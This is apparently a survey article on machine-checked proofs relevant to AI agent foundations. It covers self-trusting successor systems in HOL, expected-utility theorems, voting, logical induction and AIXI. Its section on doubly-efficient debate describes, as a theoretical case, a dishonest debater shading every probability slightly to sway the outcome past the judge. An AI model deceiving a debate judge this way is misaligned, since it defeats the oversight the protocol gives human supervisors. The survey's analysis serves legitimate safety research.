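HOL's polymorphism caused the most important difficulties, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A polymorphic constant such as equality has a different meaning at each type, and the program has to keep these meanings apart in µ, where everything is a set. Earlier theoretical work had not made this problem obvious, and Fallenstein saw finding such problems as a reason to do the engineering.

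### Model polymorphism

The theorem allows an agent to trust a successor once. The successor's proofs may use only HOL's ordinary axioms, so the successor can't assume that µ is strongly inaccessible and can't trust a successor of its own in the same way. The first agent could assume two nested inaccessible cardinals and let its successor assume one, but this repeats the descending sequence, since each successor must assume less than its predecessor.

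Model polymorphism, which Fallenstein and Nate Soares had described in a technical report, makes the number of cardinals a variable. Define LCA(t) by recursion:

- LCA(0): the type of individuals fits inside µ.
- LCA(t + 1): µ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset of which LCA(t) holds.

For the operating system, let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof in HOL of "for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)". Call such a version approved. Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves the following:

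- For every approved v and every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

Trusting the proof costs one cardinal, but installing v also uses up one update. The two cancel, as this short Lean proof shows. It takes the principle just stated as the hypothesis `reflect`:

```lean
theorem first_version_safe {V : Type} (LCA : Nat → Prop)
    (Safe : Nat → V → Prop) (Approved : V → Prop) (v₀ : V)
    (reflect : ∀ v, Approved v → ∀ t, LCA (t + 1) → Safe t v)
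    (base : Safe 0 v₀)
    (step : ∀ t, (∀ v, Approved v → Safe t v) → Safe (t + 1) v₀) :
    ∀ t, LCA t → Safe t v₀
  | 0, _ => base
  | t + 1, h => step t (fun v hv => reflect v hv t h)
```

The hypothesis `base` is an ordinary verification of the first version v₀, leaving out its replacement mechanism. The hypothesis `step` is that v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if everything it can install is safe for t. The conclusion has the form that v₀ requires of an update. Because the same argument works in inner HOL, v₀ can approve a copy of itself, and the copy can approve another. An update with a different mechanism can also pass if it comes with a proof of the same form.

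This does not contradict Löb's theorem because HOL never proves unconditionally that its theorems are true, and every approval carries the condition LCA(t). To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, its designers have to assume LCA(t) for every t, which HOL can't prove. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that adding a Mahlo cardinal to ZFC makes it possible to construct a model of HOL in which LCA(t) holds for every t. This is a much stronger assumption, but not an unusual one in set theory.

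The cancellation also depends on counting updates. A system that breaks a safety rule does so after some finite number of updates, t, so it is enough to cover every t. A goal like "finish the task eventually" doesn't reduce to a series of such cases, so an agent with that kind of goal would need a different argument.

### The agent is still missing

The reflection principle is machine-checked, and it counts as grade 3 because the large cardinal is part of its statement. But `Safe` is a placeholder for any relation, and the operating system is an illustration without code. To prove a theorem about an agent, someone would have to define the agent's program, its environment and safe behaviour, and prove the counterparts of `base` and `step`.

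Fallenstein and Kumar left this to future work. MIRI said their next goal was toy agents in HOL that reason with model polymorphism, and the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a recommended grant of $36,750 for the project. In his 2017 slides, Kumar called proofs about AI systems premature in general because it was still unclear what to specify, but he named reflective reasoning as the one area where formal methods could already help. No machine-checked agent of this kind seems to have followed.

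Fallenstein and Soares showed on paper in 2014 that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove certain basic properties of their environment. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that causal graphs with a particular structure meet this condition. These agent designs would be natural first targets for formalization. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to sentences, offers another approach to self-trust.

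Other researchers have used the self-formalization of HOL to study proof assistants. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach built on it to verify a version of the logic in which one constant can have separate definitions at different types. A proof checker can also replace itself without trusting its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a theorem prover that accepts a new proof checker if it has a proof that the old one could already prove everything the new one can. This doesn't require showing that the theorems are true, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle, but the new checker can only add convenience and can't prove anything the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a variant that would accept any checker whose theorems are provably true.

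*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) is the closest recent work. It covers programs that modify the interpreter that runs them. Each modification needs a Lean proof that existing programs will keep their results. In one example, a program changes what it means to apply a number, so that `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still evaluates to 3. Lean accepts the proof for this change, but no valid proof exists for a change that doubles every numerical result.

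Amin expects language models to propose such changes along with their proofs. The rules for accepting a change can also change if the level above approves, but Lean's kernel stays fixed and outside the system, so the interpreter doesn't have to trust its own proofs. This is similar to the operating system whose replacement mechanism never changes. A system without a fixed outside checker would need the proof theory of iterated reflection, which Amin lists as an open question.

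## Which alignment-relevant theorems outside provability logic have been machine-checked?

Many arguments about how a capable agent would behave assume that it maximizes expected utility. The usual justification is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected utility from four axioms about preferences. The theorem has had a complete proof in Isabelle since 2018. A Lean version from 2025 uses a faulty axiom, which no kernel could have detected because kernels check only whether a proof follows from its assumptions.

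### Preferences and expected utility

Take a finite set of outcomes. A lottery assigns each outcome a probability, and the agent compares lotteries. Write p ≿ q if the agent likes p at least as much as q, p ≻ q if it strictly prefers p, and p ∼ q if it is indifferent. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that runs p with probability α and r otherwise. The axioms are:

- **Completeness:** for any p and q, p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
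- **Transitivity:** if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- **Independence:** if 0 < α ≤ 1, then p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.
- **Continuity:** if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then q ∼ αp + (1 − α)r for some α from 0 to 1.

By the theorem, an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≿ q if and only if u has at least as high an expected value under p as under q.

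It is easy to check that expected utility satisfies the axioms. The other direction takes four steps:

1. Since there are finitely many outcomes, one is best and one is worst. By independence, no lottery is better than getting the best outcome for certain, or worse than getting the worst.
2. If the agent is indifferent between the best and the worst outcome, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant u will do.
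3. Otherwise, continuity provides for each outcome x a mixture of the best and the worst that is exactly as good as x. By independence, more weight on the best outcome is always strictly better, so only one weight works. Let u(x) be that weight.
4. Given a lottery, replace each outcome with its equivalent mixture. By independence the agent doesn't mind. What remains is a mixture of the best and the worst outcome, and the weight on the best is the lottery's expected utility.

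Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and is indifferent between tea and a 70% chance of coffee with water otherwise. If we set the utility of coffee to 1 and water to 0, tea has utility 0.7. An even chance of tea or water has expected utility 0.35, so it is as good as a 35% chance of coffee with water otherwise.

*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves both directions of the theorem in Isabelle, using almost 2,400 lines and more than 120 lemmas. It takes lotteries from Isabelle's probability library and assumes only that the set of outcomes is finite and not empty, so the result is grade 3. The theorem also holds for infinite sets of outcomes, but the paper does not formalize that case.

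Most of the work went into steps that a textbook would skip. In *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, Parsert comments that one lemma never appears in the literature: if p ∼ q, then αr + (1 − α)p ∼ αr + (1 − α)q. The independence axiom only covers changes to the first part of a mixture, so the proof has to swap the two parts, apply the axiom with weight 1 − α, and swap them back. Parsert also introduces each assumption only where the proof needs it. For instance, the lemma that more weight on the better lottery is always better doesn't depend on continuity or on the number of outcomes.

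### A Lean version with a faulty axiom

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a formalization of the same theorem in Lean 4. Its continuity axiom differs from the one above:

- If p ≿ q, q ≿ r and p ≻ r, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

Li considers this more precise than the classical version. Textbooks that use this form require p ≻ q and q ≻ r, though, while Li's axiom also applies when q is p itself. It then requires some mixture of p with the worse lottery r to be strictly better than p. For the agent in the example, some gamble between coffee and water would have to be better than coffee. Independence implies the opposite, so the axioms together rule out every strict preference. Here is a proof in Lean without any library:

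```lean
theorem no_strict_preference {L W : Type} (pref : L → L → Prop)
    (mix : L → L → W → L) (flip : W → W)
    (mix_self : ∀ p a, mix p p a = p)
    (mix_flip : ∀ p r a, mix r p (flip a) = mix p r a)
    (refl : ∀ p, pref p p)
    (indep : ∀ p q r a, pref p q ∧ ¬ pref q p →
      pref (mix p r a) (mix q r a) ∧ ¬ pref (mix q r a) (mix p r a))
    (cont : ∀ p q r, pref p q → pref q r → ¬ pref r p →
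      ∃ a b, (pref (mix p r a) q ∧ ¬ pref q (mix p r a)) ∧
             (pref q (mix p r b) ∧ ¬ pref (mix p r b) q))
    (p r : L) : ¬ (pref p r ∧ ¬ pref r p) := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨a, _, ⟨h1, _⟩, _⟩ := cont p p r (refl p) h.1 h.2
  have h2 := (indep p r p (flip a) h).2
  rw [mix_self, mix_flip] at h2
  exact h2 h1
```

`L` is the type of lotteries, `W` is the type of weights strictly between 0 and 1, and `flip` maps a weight a to 1 − a. The hypothesis `refl` follows from completeness.

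The only agent that satisfies Li's axioms is one that is indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem is therefore true, but it covers only this agent, whose utility function is constant. This is a milder form of assuming an interface that nothing can satisfy, and neither the kernel nor `#print axioms` would detect it.

The written proof already showed signs of an error. Li takes the weight for an outcome to be the lower limit of a set of weights, and derives that this limit is always below 1. But Li also notes that the best outcome has utility 1. These claims can't both be true for an agent that prefers some outcomes to others.

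Trying to prove that an ordinary expected utility maximizer satisfies the axioms would have exposed the error. Li writes that utility-based preferences satisfy all of them, but the Lean code proves this only for independence. Trying to prove it for continuity would have failed for every utility function that isn't constant.

The repair looks easy. The axiom can require p ≻ q and q ≻ r, and the proof can treat the cases q ∼ p and q ∼ r separately, with weights 1 and 0. Li's appendix would still need more Lean code, because its code ends with the construction of u and it describes the last steps of the existence proof in words. The uniqueness argument, which shows that two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in their zero point and unit, is unaffected because it doesn't use continuity.

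### Definitions with "AI" in their names

Li also claims that the formalization provides a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. Readers can assess this claim by checking whether each item in that part of the Lean code is a theorem, a definition or an assumption.

The main item, `AlignedAIPreferences`, is a definition. It lists conditions that an AI system's preferences must meet to count as aligned, and three of them matter here:

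- **A utility function represents the system's preferences.** This is the conclusion of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but the definition requires it separately instead of deriving it.
- **The system defers to humans.** The intended condition is that the system prefers p to q if humans like p at least as much as everything that they like q at least as much as. The code has p and q the wrong way round. If humans prefer medicine to poison, a system that meets the condition as written must like poison at least as much as medicine.
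- **The system avoids catastrophes.** If a lottery p might lead to a catastrophic outcome, there must be a lottery q with q ≿ p. Since p ≿ p, one can always choose p for q, so this condition excludes nothing.

In the code for reward learning, Li uses Lean's keyword `axiom` to assume without proof that a learned reward model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a non-empty set of human comparisons that never directly contradict each other. This follows immediately if the model's preferences come from its utility function, since any two real numbers can be compared. But the code makes this link only by default, so a user can define a model whose preferences are unrelated to its utility function. For example, a model might prefer one lottery to another and make no other comparisons. It fits a data set containing only that comparison, so the axiom implies that its preferences are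 complete, which they aren't. One can therefore prove a contradiction from the axiom, though `#print axioms` would show which theorems depend on it.

For safe exploration in reinforcement learning, Li defines a policy as safe if it never takes an action whose safety value is below a threshold. The one lemma about such policies is that comparing actions by expected utility is complete and transitive. The definition already includes this property as a condition, and the proof just cites it. The accompanying text also mentions a verified bound on regret (how much reward a policy loses compared with the best one), but the code for this part contains none.

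A function meant to compute a utility function from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, which happens to be a correct answer given the faulty continuity axiom. A comment in the code nevertheless shows sample results for four technology stocks, including 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft.

The theorems in Li's paper are about preferences in general, and the part on AI adds definitions and assumptions. A correct von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to an AI system that meets the axioms, but it does not show which outcomes the system prefers.

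### Voting, games and decision processes

An AI system that serves many people needs some way to combine their preferences. Two classical theorems limit what is possible when there are at least three options:

- **Arrow's theorem.** Suppose a rule turns the rankings of finitely many individuals into a group ranking. If it respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how individuals rank those two, then it always follows the strict preferences of one particular individual.
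- **The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.** Suppose a rule picks a single winner, and at least three options can win. Then either one individual always decides, or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

Tobias Nipkow published Isabelle proofs of both in 2008, and Freek Wiedijk checked Arrow's theorem in 2009 in Mizar, an older proof assistant based on set theory. Lean proofs of both are part of a new library for computational economics, which *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes as an early-stage project. The library has over 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems and lemmas, with no added axioms.

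The library also covers results that agent foundations takes from game theory, including the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, a version of Zermelo's theorem on games with perfect information, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist. Kuhn's theorem, that every finite game with perfect information has an equilibrium in pure strategies, is still on the list of targets for Lean, but René Vestergaard formalized it in Coq in 2006, and Stéphane Le Roux later generalized it.

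Bei and colleagues define preference relations, strategies and similar notions once and use those definitions throughout the library. Someone who wants to prove a theorem about agents' preferences could start from them. The library is also meant to hold open problems as grade 1 statements. One is whether indivisible goods can always be divided so that nobody would envy another person's share after any single item was removed from it. When the value of a share is the sum of its items' values, the answer is known for up to three people.

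A second Lean library has the same name but a different purpose. Garg (2026), in *ECONCSLIB*, reports that language models formalized 20 research papers in full, 14 of them his own, and four more in part. The code totals 986,391 lines. Two of the four partial formalizations need results in computational complexity that Lean's libraries lack.

Garg's library includes Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning and the usual setting for theorems about power-seeking. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Under the workflow, people are meant to compare each paper's main statements with the Lean version, but not to review the shared definitions behind them. Anyone using those definitions in a theorem about agents would have to read them carefully first.

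### Debate

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a simple program decides who wins. In the original version, the honest debater could need exponentially many steps. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, which keeps the work manageable for both the judge and an honest debater.

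Their theorem is about a long computation that repeatedly consults human judgement. A person might answer the same question differently on different days, so the model treats human judgement as an oracle that answers yes to each question with some fixed probability. Running the whole computation would take far too many questions. Instead, the debaters go through it together:

1. At each question, the first debater states the probability that the human would answer yes.
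2. The second debater accepts this number or objects to it.
3. If the second debater accepts, the answer is drawn at random with the stated probability, and the computation continues.
4. If the second debater objects, the judge puts this one question to the human many times. The first debater wins if the share of yes answers is close to the stated probability, and otherwise the second debater wins.
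5. If there is no objection by the end, the first debater wins exactly when the computation's output is yes.

The judge examines at most one question, however long the computation is. An honest debater has to estimate the probability at every step, so its work grows only slightly faster than the length of the computation.

A dishonest first debater could try to change the output by misstating every probability by too little for the judge to notice. This works very well for some computations. Suppose the output is yes only if the human answers yes to all of 1,000 questions, and the true probability of each yes is 1. If the first debater claims 0.999 each time, the chance that the output is yes falls from 100% to about 37%. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every probability by at most δ changes this chance by at most Kδ, for some fixed K. The number of samples the judge needs to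 detect errors that matter grows roughly with K².

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean 4 proof of the theorem in November 2023. The formal statement has two parts, both with the probability 3/5:

- **Completeness:** if the correct answer is yes, an honest first debater wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the second debater does.
- **Soundness:** if the correct answer is no, an honest second debater wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the first debater does.

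Irving explained that the 3/5 probability bounds only need to exceed 1/2. One can then repeat the debate and take the majority result. If each debate is right with probability 3/5, the majority of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time. Without repetition, the bounds can't be much higher because the computation may be unreliable. If it gives the correct answer with probability 2/3, for example, a bound of 3/5 leaves only 1/15 for misstated probabilities and sampling errors.

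"Correct" here means the answer that the computation would usually give if a human answered all its questions. If people are consistently wrong about some question, an honest debater has to defend the wrong answer. The theorem also assumes that someone has broken the task into questions that people can answer, and that one debater follows the honest strategy. No theorem about the rules of debate can settle whether training would produce such a debater. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper a baby step, and saw the code partly as groundwork for formalizing later results.

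### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most million-bit strings don't, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

The choice of programming language makes little difference to the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A program in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so for any string, switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter.

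Elliot Catt and Michael Norrish formalized Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4 in 2021, including the theorem that no program can compute it. The proof is by contradiction. If such a program existed, one could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with complexity above n. The second program contains only the first program, a few more instructions and the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. The string it prints therefore has a program shorter than n bits, which contradicts its complexity being above n.

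Universal induction, an idealised method of prediction, uses the same notion of program length. It gives each n-bit program that reproduces the data so far the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count more. If every string of bits were a program, the weights for each length would add up to 1 and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The method therefore requires a language in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at most 1. Changing to another such language changes the total weight behind any prediction by at most a constant factor, for the same reason that complexity changes by at most a constant.

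## What would it take to formalize logical induction and the other main results?

Universal induction deals with uncertainty about what will happen next, but it assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to sentences like "the digit is a 7" before anyone has proved or refuted them.

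As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a machine-checked version of logical induction, or a Lean version of AIXI, the idealised agent based on universal induction. The central argument about logical induction is short and uses mostly standard mathematics. Formalizing what the theorem means by an efficient trader would probably take more work.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share of a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 60% on some day, anyone may buy or sell shares of φ at 60 cents that day. In slightly simplified form, the definitions are:

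- A market is a sequence of price lists, one per day. Each list gives every sentence a rational price from 0 to 1, and only finitely many prices are above 0.
- A deductive process publishes a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. For PA, it could publish on day n all theorems with a proof of at most n symbols.
- A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything published so far true.
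- A trading strategy for day n is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell of each sentence, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including day n.
- A trader is a sequence of trading strategies. It is efficient if a program can write down the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

The value of a trader's holdings in a world is what its shares are worth there minus what it paid for them. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

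For example, suppose a market prices both φ and ¬φ at 30 cents every day. Each day, a trader can buy one share of each for 60 cents, and the pair is worth a dollar in every plausible world. The trader gains 40 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market.

The criterion also counts gains in worlds that are plausible but not actual. Suppose PA neither proves nor refutes φ, and the market prices φ at 0 forever. A trader that takes a free share of φ every day can't lose anything, and by day n it has n dollars in the worlds where φ is true. These worlds always remain plausible, so the trader exploits the market even if φ is false. A formal definition that counted only gains in the actual world would be easier to write but would miss this exploitation.

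### Constructing the market

The simplest case is a single trader whose strategy is known in advance. Each day, the market maker looks for prices at which this trader can't gain. Suppose there is only one sentence. If the trader buys 10 × (0.5 − price) shares, a price of 50 cents works because the trader then buys nothing. If the trader buys one share whatever the price, the price has to be a dollar. But if it buys a share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, it gains at least 50 cents in some world at every price. The definition excludes this strategy because it isn't continuous.

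With several sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the market maker has to find all the prices together. The proof uses a function that takes a price list, adds to each price the number of shares the trader orders at those prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This function is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some price list unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost a dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it doesn't gain in any world.

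The fixed point may have irrational coordinates, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to compute it. The market maker therefore searches through rational price lists until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in every world. Such a list exists near the fixed point by continuity. The trader gains at most one dollar over all days.

Garrabrant and colleagues combine all efficient traders into one, the trading firm. A single trader could lose more than the others gain, so each trader has a budget. A trader with a budget of b dollars trades normally until it places an order that could bring its total losses above b in some plausible world. The firm scales this order down to fit the budget and accepts no more orders from that trader. For example, if a trader has one dollar left and orders ten shares at 50 cents each, it could lose five dollars, so it gets only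 two shares. Since the firm places its order before the day's prices are fixed, the scaling factor has to be a continuous function of those prices.

The firm then needs a list of all efficient traders. For every k and b from 1 up, it runs a copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars and multiplies its orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active at any time. There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day all sufficiently large ones lead to the same order, so a geometric series adds them up. If trader k exploits the market, its losses stay below some b, so the copy with that budget always trades normally and gains without limit. All the copies together can lose at most two dollars, so the others can't cancel this gain, and the firm exploits the market as well.

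The logical inductor is the market that sets its prices against the trading firm every day. The firm gains at most one dollar, so it doesn't exploit this market, and therefore no efficient trader does. Here is the last step in Lean:

```lean
theorem no_efficient_trader_exploits {Trader Market : Type}
    (Efficient : Trader → Prop) (Exploits : Trader → Market → Prop)
    (market : Market) (firm : Trader)
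    (pooling : ∀ t, Efficient t → Exploits t market → Exploits firm market)
    (pricing : ¬ Exploits firm market) :
    ∀ t, Efficient t → ¬ Exploits t market :=
  fun t ht h => pricing (pooling t ht h)
```

The work is to prove `pooling` and `pricing` for concrete definitions. But `Efficient` can be any property here, and the construction requires only that a program can list the traders, regardless of how fast they run. A good first target would therefore be the more general theorem that for every computable list of traders there is a computable market that none of them exploits. This theorem doesn't mention polynomial time, and proving it would be a grade 3 result.

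Proving computability adds work even there. A Lean proof can establish that suitable prices exist without providing an algorithm, so a separate proof must show that a program can carry out the whole construction, including the search for prices. Leaving this out would shorten the formalization, but the main result of the 2016 paper is that such an algorithm exists.

### Why efficiency is the harder part

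Mathlib offers little help with polynomial time. Its predecessor, mathlib3, gained a definition of polynomial-time computation for Turing machines in the change *define computable (in polytime) for TMs*. That change proved only that the identity function meets a stronger, constant-time version of the definition. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) reports that Mathlib still doesn't define any complexity classes. There isn't even an agreed definition of the language a Turing machine recognizes, according to *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026).

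Turing machines are awkward to reason about formally. A mathematician can compose two functions by writing g(f(x)), but composing two Turing machines requires showing where the first leaves its output, that the second can start from there, and how many steps both take. Forster and colleagues verified a universal Turing machine in Rocq and, after about 19,000 lines, called Turing machines "inherently infeasible for the formalisation of any computability or complexity theoretic result", as quoted by Senellart and Gnatenko. Gäher and Kunze later proved the Cook–Levin theorem, that satisfiability is NP-complete, using the λ-calculus as their main model of computation, but still found the resource analysis a major overhead. Balbach proved the same theorem in Isabelle using Turing machines.

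Senellart and Gnatenko define complexity classes through logic instead of machines. For instance, their polynomial-time problems are those definable in a certain extension of first-order logic. They proved 73 completeness results this way. Their classes contain only yes-or-no problems, but a trader outputs a formula. One could ask, for each bit of the formula's code, whether that bit is 1, but this would make the definition of a trader harder to read.

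*Complexitylib*, another Lean library, uses Turing machines with several tapes. It defines FP, the class of functions computable in polynomial time, and includes a universal machine that simulates all others. It also includes a proof that its class of polynomial-time problems matches the one in CSLib, which is intended to be for computer science what Mathlib is for mathematics (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). So it is now possible to define efficient traders in Lean without starting from scratch.

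In the definition, a trader's program has to receive the number n as a string of n ones. The program may run for a time polynomial in n, but complexity classes measure time against the length of the input, and n has only about log n binary digits. If the program receives n in binary instead, the definition still compiles, but it covers far fewer traders, and the criterion becomes much weaker.

The firm also needs a list of efficient traders. No program can decide whether a given machine always runs in polynomial time, so one lists all pairs of a machine and a polynomial p, and runs the machine for at most p(n) steps on day n. If the machine hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it places no order that day. Every efficient trader appears in this list. Because the existence proof needs nothing more from the list and allows the market to be slow, nobody has to prove that any particular program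 runs in polynomial time.

That changes with the theorems about how logical inductors behave. One example is the theorem that the price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ didn't converge, there would be numbers a < b such that it falls below a and rises above b infinitely often. A trader could then exploit the market by repeatedly buying near a and selling near b. The contradiction requires a proof that this trader is efficient. Its order on day n depends on how many shares it already holds, and therefore on its earlier orders. If each day's formula contained the formulas for all earlier days, it would double in length every day, so the formal language for strategies must let formulas share parts. The 2016 paper proves dozens of such theorems, and many need their own trader.

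*Machine-Checked Arithmetic Bit Complexity of the Kannan-Bachem Smith Normal Form* (2026) shows what a formal proof of polynomial time can look like. It bounds the bit complexity of an algorithm for integer matrices by giving each function a degree d and a proof that its value is at most (n + b + 2)ᵈ, where n and b measure the input. Adding two functions gives the larger of their degrees plus one, multiplying them adds their degrees, substituting one into another multiplies their degrees, and a constant a gets degree a. One of the final bounds has degree 5,208, which is useless as an estimate of running time but would be good enough for logical induction, where any polynomial will do. Complexitylib's proof of Cobham's theorem might also help. The theorem characterizes FP as the functions that can be built from a few basic ones by composition and a restricted kind of recursion, so one could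 build a trader that way without mentioning machines.

Some projects can avoid the problem by leaving out running times. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning theory of agents, has a polynomial-time algorithm for predicting the next letter of a text. Its number of mistakes depends on how briefly one can describe the text by copying evenly spaced letters from earlier positions. Kosoy also considered descriptions that interleave shorter texts (abc, AB and 1234 become aA1bB2c). She proved that the shortest copying description of a text of length n is at most about n^(1/3) times as long as the shortest interleaving one, and asked whether this bound is the best possible. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) shows that the correct exponent is 1/4. So this argument doesn't guarantee that the algorithm makes few mistakes on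 every text with a short interleaving description.

AI systems found Mayer's proofs and wrote the Lean code. The code covers all of the paper's own argument, which is about the sizes of finite descriptions. The question matters because of Kosoy's theorem about the polynomial-time algorithm, but the formalization does not include that theorem.

### What the libraries have

The existence of a logical inductor doesn't depend on arithmetic, since the deductive process can output sentences in any formal language. Arithmetic is needed for sentences about computations, including the market's own prices. For example, for each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly if its price on day n is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices approach 50 cents as n grows. The proof requires a theory that can represent computable functions, meaning that if f(n) = y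 for a computable function f, the theory proves that y is the only value of f at n.

Saitou and Noguchi proved a slightly weaker result, even for a very weak arithmetic called R₀. For every set of numbers that a program can list, there is a formula that a suitable theory proves for exactly the numbers in the set. Applied to a function's input-output pairs, this gives a proof of each correct value but not a proof that other values are wrong. The standard way to get the missing proofs in PA is to make the formula pick out the smallest successful computation.

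| Step | Formal ingredient | State in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Setting prices | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | in EconCSLib |
| Searching for rational prices | theory of computable functions | in Mathlib, but the search has to be coded |
| Budgeting traders | continuous formulas for scaling factors | to be written, with no major theorem missing |
| Defining efficient traders | polynomial-time functions | in *Complexitylib*, but strategies have to be coded as strings |
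| Listing efficient traders | simulation with a time limit | universal machine in *Complexitylib*, list to be written |
| Proving properties of the market | proofs that particular traders are efficient | Cobham's theorem in *Complexitylib*, the rest to be written |
| Sentences about computations | arithmetic that represents computable functions | weaker form by Saitou and Noguchi |

None of the big theorems is entirely missing, but they are in separate libraries, which don't always use the same version of Lean. Complexitylib, for instance, uses a later version than Senellart and Gnatenko's library. Someone would have to combine the relevant parts before using them in one proof.

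### AIXI and Solomonoff induction

Formalizing universal induction, also called Solomonoff induction, requires a universal machine and semimeasures. A semimeasure ν gives each finite string x of bits a weight, such that ν(x0) + ν(x1) is at most ν(x) and the empty string has weight at most 1. With ordinary probabilities the sum would equal ν(x), but here it can be smaller because a program may print x and then run forever without printing another bit. These semimeasures are lower-semicomputable, meaning a program can produce lower bounds that get closer and closer to each weight, without ever showing how close they are.

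The Lean formalization of algorithmic information theory has progressed a lot in one year. In February, Milovanov's *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (2026) announced a library with the basic theorems. By June, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* listed lower-semicomputable semimeasures and their mixtures, but described this layer as still in development. The current description, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, lists Solomonoff induction. It also mentions a counterexample to a lemma in the printed proof of one of Milovanov's theorems on prediction.

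The main fact about the universal mixture ξ is that it dominates every computable source of data. If the shortest program for a source μ has K bits, ξ gives each string at least 2⁻ᴷ times the weight that μ does. The logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore at most K log 2, however long x is. This logarithm is the sum of contributions from each prediction, so the total expected squared error is also at most K log 2. For a source whose shortest program has 100 bits, this bound is about 69.

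AIXI uses a similar mixture over environments that respond to its actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Formalizing it also requires defining these environments and the expected reward over an infinite future, and proving that a best action exists. Semimeasures make expected reward ambiguous. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 on the first step and then stops with probability 1/2. The expected reward is 1 if every reward counts once the agent has received it, but 1/2 if only histories that never stop count. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that people sometimes interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, and argue that it is just as natural to treat it as complete ignorance of what comes next. A formalization would have to choose one definition of expected reward or cover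 several.

Lean can define AIXI even though no program can compute it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, so no program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and always settle on the right one. A limit-computable version of AIXI achieves expected reward within ε of the best possible. Formalizing these results would also require the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies problems by how far they are from being computable. Existing work on reinforcement learning, such as Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean*, covers methods like temporal-difference learning, which usually assume an environment whose states contain all the relevant information, while AIXI has to consider its entire history.

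### Reflective oracles

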